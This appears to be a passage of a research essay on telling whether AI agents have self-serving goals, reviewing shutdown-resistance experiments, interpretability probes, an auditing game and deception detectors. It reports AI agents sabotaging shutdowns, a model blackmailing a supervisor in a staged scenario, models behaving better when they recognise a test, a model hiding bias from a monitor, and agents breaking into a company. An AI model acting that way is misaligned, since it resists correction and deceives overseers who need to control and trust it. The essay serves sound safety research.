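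If models feel something like solidarity with other AIs, they should do less for a human than for another AI. The replication tested this by keeping the history of cooperation the same but replacing the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the AI and human versions, which favours a general reluctance to cause harm over solidarity. It used about 50 runs per condition, so it could have missed a small difference. It reproduced the direction of most of the original results but not always their size. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different rates when they repeated their tests on that model.

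If the coaching agent had to score a worker whose job was at risk, it might inflate the score because it was reluctant to cause harm. It would then be disobeying the employer to benefit the worker, with no gain for itself. An employer who had read about shutdown resistance, and recorded only that the agent disobeyed, might wrongly conclude that it was protecting itself.

A study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford went further in removing other motives by giving groups of agents no task to complete. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers told the agents only to explore their surroundings, where they could find out that one of them was due for shutdown. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs.

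The researchers then varied the situation. Sabotage became more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger and when the researchers presented shutdown as routine. Forbidding sabotage only partly reduced it. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but sabotage rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

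The explanation that best fits Palisade's results doesn't apply here, because the agents had no work to protect. But the planned shutdown may have been the most striking thing in an otherwise empty environment, and a model with no instructions could easily have assumed the exercise was about the shutdown. The effect of giving the agents an unrelated task supports this reading. The effect of describing the shutdown as routine fits it too, but would also fit a real reluctance to harm, since a routine pause does less harm than a permanent end. In practice, the employer can take from this that busy agents rarely interfered, and the coaching agent would normally be busy.

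### How far a result should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a self-regarding goal, such as staying in use for its own sake. The employer tries to shut the agent down, and it resists. An agent with a self-regarding goal would do this with a probability of 0.8. An agent without one would do it with a probability of 0.4, because it might want to finish its task, misread the order or play a role. Bayes' rule then gives

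(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%

Seeing the agent resist should raise the employer's estimate only from 10% to 18%, because resistance is just twice as likely under one goal as under the other.

Now the employer states clearly that shutdown takes priority, and the agent resists again. Suppose an agent would do this with probability 0.7 if it had a self-regarding goal and 0.05 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is now 14, so the estimated probability that the agent has such a goal rises from 18% to about 76%. If the agent complies instead, the estimate falls to about 7%, lower than where it began.

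The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, which is based on the assumption that a clear order removes nearly every innocent reason for resisting. Grok 4's record suggests that this assumption may be wrong. If an agent without a self-regarding goal would still resist 35% of the time, perhaps because training had made it reluctant to leave tasks unfinished, the same evidence raises the estimate only to about 31%.

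The employer could then offer a better replacement. Suppose the agent recommends it, which has a probability of 0.2 if the agent has a self-regarding goal and 0.8 if it doesn't. The estimated probability that the agent has such a goal then falls from 76% to about 44%. The employer would still have good reason not to trust the agent, because it disobeyed a clear order, but would be much less sure that it was protecting itself.

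Repeating the same test adds less evidence than it seems to. An agent that misreads the first, ambiguous order once will probably misread it every time, so ten cases of resistance to that order are not independent evidence. If the employer treated them as independent, the ratio of 2 would apply ten times and the estimate would rise from 10% to over 99%. From a hundred runs of one scenario, the employer would learn precisely how often the agent resists in that scenario, but little more about why. Different scenarios with different weaknesses would give the employer better evidence of the reason.

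### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the model taking the situation at face value. Google DeepMind's researchers checked Gemini's reasoning after the shutdown message. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once, this reasoning mentioned the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was warned that a shutdown might come, it failed less often, but its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89% of the failures. A model that takes a shutdown message for a puzzle may try to get round it as part of solving the puzzle.

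A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose an agent with a self-regarding goal would normally comply with the clarified order with probability 0.3, but does so with probability 0.9 because it realises that the employer is testing it. If it complies, the employer's estimate of the probability that it has such a goal falls from 18% to only about 17%, instead of to 7%. Good behaviour in a test that the agent can recognise is therefore poor evidence that it has no such goal.

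Staged scenarios cause a further problem when the plot itself suggests what to do. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor would shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It blackmailed him. News Ghana puts the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 at about 84%. The emails supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret, a combination that appears many times in the human fiction used to train the model. Gerson and Aditya advise researchers not to build an environment that supplies both a bad action and a justification for it, because the model may just be following the scenario's cues.

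More realistic staging has limits. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 such environments, say that current models generally don't show the behaviour of interest consistently unless the setup is somewhat contrived. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* notes the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. A rate of 84% or 99.7% describes one scenario, and an employer can't treat it as the chance that a deployed agent will do the same.

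Researchers can test for role-play by varying the drama of the wording and the stakes separately. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would "never run again", and its researchers suspected that such dramatic wording makes models infer they are in a story. According to Futurism, they thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because models still resisted when it was clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. But that resistance is also evidence against a survival motive, since a model that wanted only to survive would have had much less reason to resist.

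The employer could show the coaching agent four versions of a message. Two would announce the agent's own removal, and two the removal of an old accounting program. In each pair, one version would describe the removal as a routine update and the other as a permanent deletion. If the agent is playing a role, it should resist more when the message describes a permanent deletion, whichever program is being removed. If it has a self-regarding goal, it should resist its own removal more than the accounting program's, even when both are described as routine updates.

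An employer that uses the agent with many workers can run a test without staging a false situation. It sets each contract's renewal date at random, then compares the agent's coaching when a renewal is near with its coaching when the renewal is months away. If workers get less teaching and more hour-by-hour instruction just before a renewal, the agent is responding to its own prospects, whether it wants to stay in use as an end in itself or as a means to output. Because the dates are real, the agent has no deception to detect. The test works only if the agent knows the dates, however, and an agent that suspects the employer is making the comparison can keep its coaching the same all year.

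## Evidence from inside the system

An agent that suspects it is being tested can keep its coaching the same, but it may find it harder to hide the calculations behind the coaching. A developer who has the trained network can record those calculations and search them for a goal. An employer who only rents the software usually can't, and would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor.

### What a probe can show

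As a neural network processes an input, it produces lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose the scheduling and coaching system runs on a large network, and the developer wants to know whether it tracks the worker's tiredness. The developer would run the system through thousands of simulated weeks, record the activations, label each week with the simulated worker's true tiredness, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations.

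The simplest probes are *linear*. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. If two activations are 0.5 and 2, and the weights for "tired" are 1 and 3, then "tired" scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 6.5. Researchers often prefer simple probes because a powerful one might compute the answer itself from data that the network had only passed along.

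Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the activations. If the input includes the worker's start date, a probe may find it there even if no schedule depends on it. Similarly, a language-model agent that has read its own contract will probably have the renewal date somewhere in its activations, whether or not renewal is one of its goals.

To find out whether the system uses a piece of information, the developer has to change the activations that represent it and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If changing "rested" to "exhausted" in the system's representation of a worker makes it cancel overtime, its choices depend on that state. If its behaviour stays the same, the system may not use that state, or the network may hold the same information in other places that the edit missed. Such experiments could also supply the causal evidence that representationalism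 about desire requires.

### Goals and plans in small networks

The clearest results come from small networks that play games. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

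In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, always guessing "cheese" correctly predicted the agent's choice 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that circumstances determine which one it pursues. A scheduler could similarly pursue useful work when the results arrive within the week and desk time when they don't.

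About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each of which is a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was, and replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze, past the real cheese.

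This control was only partial. The agent was hard to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

I think these edits mostly gave the agent a false belief rather than a new goal, because the edited agent acts as if the cheese were somewhere else. To change the goal, the researchers would have to make the agent indifferent to cheese that it still registered. They did weaken its pursuit of cheese by subtracting the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze, but the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from it.

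Other researchers have looked for plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what each move does. The researchers guessed that a network that planned would represent, for each square, the direction it would next push a box off that square, if any. Linear probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board alone, which suggests that the network had computed them. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before its first move.

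Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent followed these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights to the activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the first step towards the long one. The table shows how often this worked in 200 levels of each kind when they edited the network's final layer.

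| What the edit was meant to do | Edit based on the probe | Random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, the box edits worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random ones.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. A later study of that network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that individual channels held the plan, so it did not need probes. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

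Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and delete its last few steps, so that another route can take over. The researchers used this finding to modify the network, making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. The agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

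This is much more direct evidence that training can produce a network that searches than anything available in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimisation. It is less clear whether the network has a separate criterion for judging plans, because the targets may matter only as places where paths begin.

Finding a plan inside the system also doesn't show what the plan is for. If the developer found that the scheduler was planning a training day three weeks ahead, the plan would look the same whether the system was aiming at output or at a renewed contract. The developer would at least know about the training day in advance, and could edit the plan's expected results to see which of them affected the schedule.

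### A language model crossing a grid

Language models are much larger and harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, by having it cross a grid one step at a time. They gave the model the whole grid as text in the prompt and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six densities of walls.

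The model made worse moves on larger and more crowded grids. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests it was responding to the task rather than to some accidental feature, such as the goal usually being on the right.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. In a separate set of grids, each with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key in 67.3% of runs.

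Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how to use keys even when there was no door. A coaching agent might likewise book a course because it offers a certificate, even if the worker has no use for one. Whatever the cause, keys diverted the model in 17% of runs, which is closer to a distraction than to a rival goal.

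The researchers next trained probes to identify what was in each square, using the model's activations from just before it began its written reasoning. A linear probe was right about only 39.1% of squares on 11 × 11 grids, but a slightly more complex one reached 75.7%. The resulting maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

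To test whether the model's bad moves made sense given what it seemed to believe, the researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Grids | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Fewest walls | 100% | 94.6% |
| Most walls | 66.6% | 65.8% |

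On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behavioural scores can't separate these two causes. But some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. The match improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

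The activations also contained some information about future moves. A decoder that had to predict ten moves at once got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, though still hard. The decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The maps also became less accurate after reasoning, so reasoning seems to improve information about the next move at the expense of information about the longer plan and the map.

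The last experiment tested whether any of this affected the model's behaviour. The researchers ran the model on pairs of 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, as long as the researchers did so at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing every layer at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model keeps its goal.

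The Sokoban studies therefore meet a standard that the GPT-OSS-20B study doesn't. GPT-OSS-20B encodes a rough map and some information about its next moves, but nobody has shown that it uses the particular states the probes read to choose those moves. Finding the goal square on the map also doesn't show that the model has a goal. The probes detected walls too, and the model wasn't trying to reach those. It represented the location of the goal square because the prompt marked it with the letter G, and an agent trying to avoid that square would also need to represent its location.

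### A detector for goal-directedness in general

A developer might look for a sign that a network has goals at all, rather than for a particular goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose that goal-directed policies resemble those that do well on *sparse* rewards, which depend on only a few states and so require foresight. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that it would arise from sparse rewards divided by the probability that it would arise from rewards spread over all states. If both kinds of reward are equally common and a classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from sparse rewards, the ratio is p / (1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

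To try this on a language model, the researchers further trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. The training scored every *token* (a word or part of a word) in the text for some copies, and only one or ten random tokens for others. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their activations. When the researchers applied it to models trained on a different set of maths problems, it still ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then the rest.

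The classifier evidently detects something about how a model was trained, but I doubt it detects goal-directedness. Scoring one random token doesn't reward a model for looking ahead the way a single reward at the end of a year would. Even a classifier that recognised foresight couldn't show whom a far-sighted scheduler served, and neither could the behavioural scores.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. They argue mainly that different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so there may be no common internal sign to find. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

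This result doesn't directly refute Xu and Rivera, whose classifier reads activations, not parameters. The Sokoban work also suggests a partial answer, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of plan in four other networks they had trained separately. But all five networks had the same architecture and played the same game. A probe that finds the renewal date in one vendor's coaching agent may be useless on another's.

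Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is searching for cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese. Similarly, an internal state of the scheduler might track entries in the log, but whether these amount to useful work depends on what the worker does at the desk. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A scheduler might likewise track how far through the year's work it is without separately representing the year's total. A search for a representation of the total would then fail, even if the system pursued that total well.

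### Finding an objective that someone planted

Auditors can test their methods on a model whose trainers already know its objective. Researchers at Anthropic did this in a 2025 auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in the reward models that score replies, and to hide this. Four human teams then investigated the model.

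United Nations University reports in its summary of the experiment that three of the four teams identified the objective, and it attributes much of their success to *sparse autoencoders*. These tools break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which match a recognisable concept. They helped the teams connect the model's odd behaviour with training data that described the biases. Using a sparse autoencoder requires access to the model's activations, which an employer who deals with a coaching agent through a chat window doesn't have.

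In the game, auditors found a hidden objective without being told what it was. This is weaker evidence that they could find an objective nobody had planted. The model had learned its objective partly from documents about biases in reward models, so the teams could look for those ideas in its activations and its data. If a coaching agent came to favour dependence because dependent workers log more, there might be no such documents to find, only a year of ordinary schedules. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a copy of the model and its training data, so other researchers can at least test which methods work on it.

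### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators often read it to find out why a model did something. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, used such records to judge the apparent motives of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A model's reasoning can be good evidence of what it failed to consider. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept walking into dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned earlier ones, which points to a lack of ability rather than another goal.

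An agent's written reasoning is limited evidence of its motives, since a model can defend harmful advice as good for the user, as Williams and colleagues' model did. If a coaching agent writes "constant guidance will help this worker", that may be its reason, or it may just be what a coach would typically write. The reasoning is more informative if the agent writes "if they learn to plan alone, I won't be renewed" and then withholds the lesson. That is strong evidence that it is putting its renewal ahead of the worker's interests, although it could still be playing a role. Rajcic and Søgaard add that interpreting logs of this reasoning requires a good deal of subjective judgement.

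Training can also make a model's writing less revealing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The first model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Similarly, if a developer penalised a coaching agent for writing about its contract, the agent might stop mentioning the contract even though it still affected the coaching.

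Smith and colleagues think that researchers can reasonably use a model's written reasoning to label deception in 2025 models, but that it may not be enough for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Suppose the coaching agent tells the employer that the worker isn't ready to plan alone. An observer who assumes the agent wants to inform the employer will conclude that it believes what it says. One who assumes it wants to be renewed can't tell, because it would say the same thing whether or not it believed it. An observer always has to work out beliefs and desires together.

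Smith and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle to building a *deception detector*, a method that would reveal when an AI is deliberately causing false beliefs. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about both what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

They compare this with deception in animals. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, the whining is more likely to be a habit. The developer could test the coaching agent in a similar way, by telling it that the employer has just watched the worker plan a whole week successfully. An agent that was trying to manage the employer's beliefs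 would change its story, while one that recommended more coaching out of habit would repeat the recommendation.

The prompt can also change what a model believes. If the employer states in the instructions that workers rarely learn to plan, the model may accept this and report that the worker isn't ready. It might report the opposite in another conversation without lying in either case.

A probe could help check the agent's reports if it can read the agent's internal estimate of how well the worker plans alone. If that estimate is high but the agent reports that the worker plans poorly, that would suggest the agent is lying. But the developer has to train the probe on cases where the agent's belief is already known, and the obvious ones are cases where the agent has no reason to mislead anyone. The probe might then fail when the agent does have a reason, for instance if the probe had learned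 to detect what the agent was about to say rather than what the agent believed.

### What a self-serving state would have to be

An internal sign that the coaching agent serves itself would have to meet several conditions. Some internal state must track the agent's own continuation, resources or condition, such as its chance of renewal, and not just contracts in general. Changing that state must change how the agent coaches, even when renewal makes no difference to anything else the agent pursues. The effect should also persist when the wording or role changes.

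The hardest possibility to rule out is that the agent values renewal only as a means to output. Suppose the developer finds one internal state that tracks the chance of renewal and another that tracks the worker's expected output, and that lowering the first makes the agent teach less and give more hour-by-hour instructions. The agent might do this because it expects a worse system to replace it, in which case the second state should fall too. To test this, the developer lowers the first state again while holding the second at its original value. If the agent goes back to teaching, it valued renewal for the sake of output. If it still teaches less, and no other aim explains this, the developer has evidence that it values renewal for its own sake.

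None of the experiments described here has found such a state, and none was designed to look for one. The maze agent tracked cheese, the Sokoban networks planned routes for boxes, and GPT-OSS-20B located a square named in its prompt. The audited model comes closest, because it pursued something its users hadn't asked for. But its objective was to score well with reward models, which isn't the same as wanting to continue.

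A scheduler rewarded for every month in operation would make a good test case for this method. Smith and colleagues consider models built for such tests promising, but warn that their beliefs and wants are as hard to establish as those of ordinary models. The scheduler might have learned to value its own continuation, or it might only have learned habits that kept earlier customers from cancelling.
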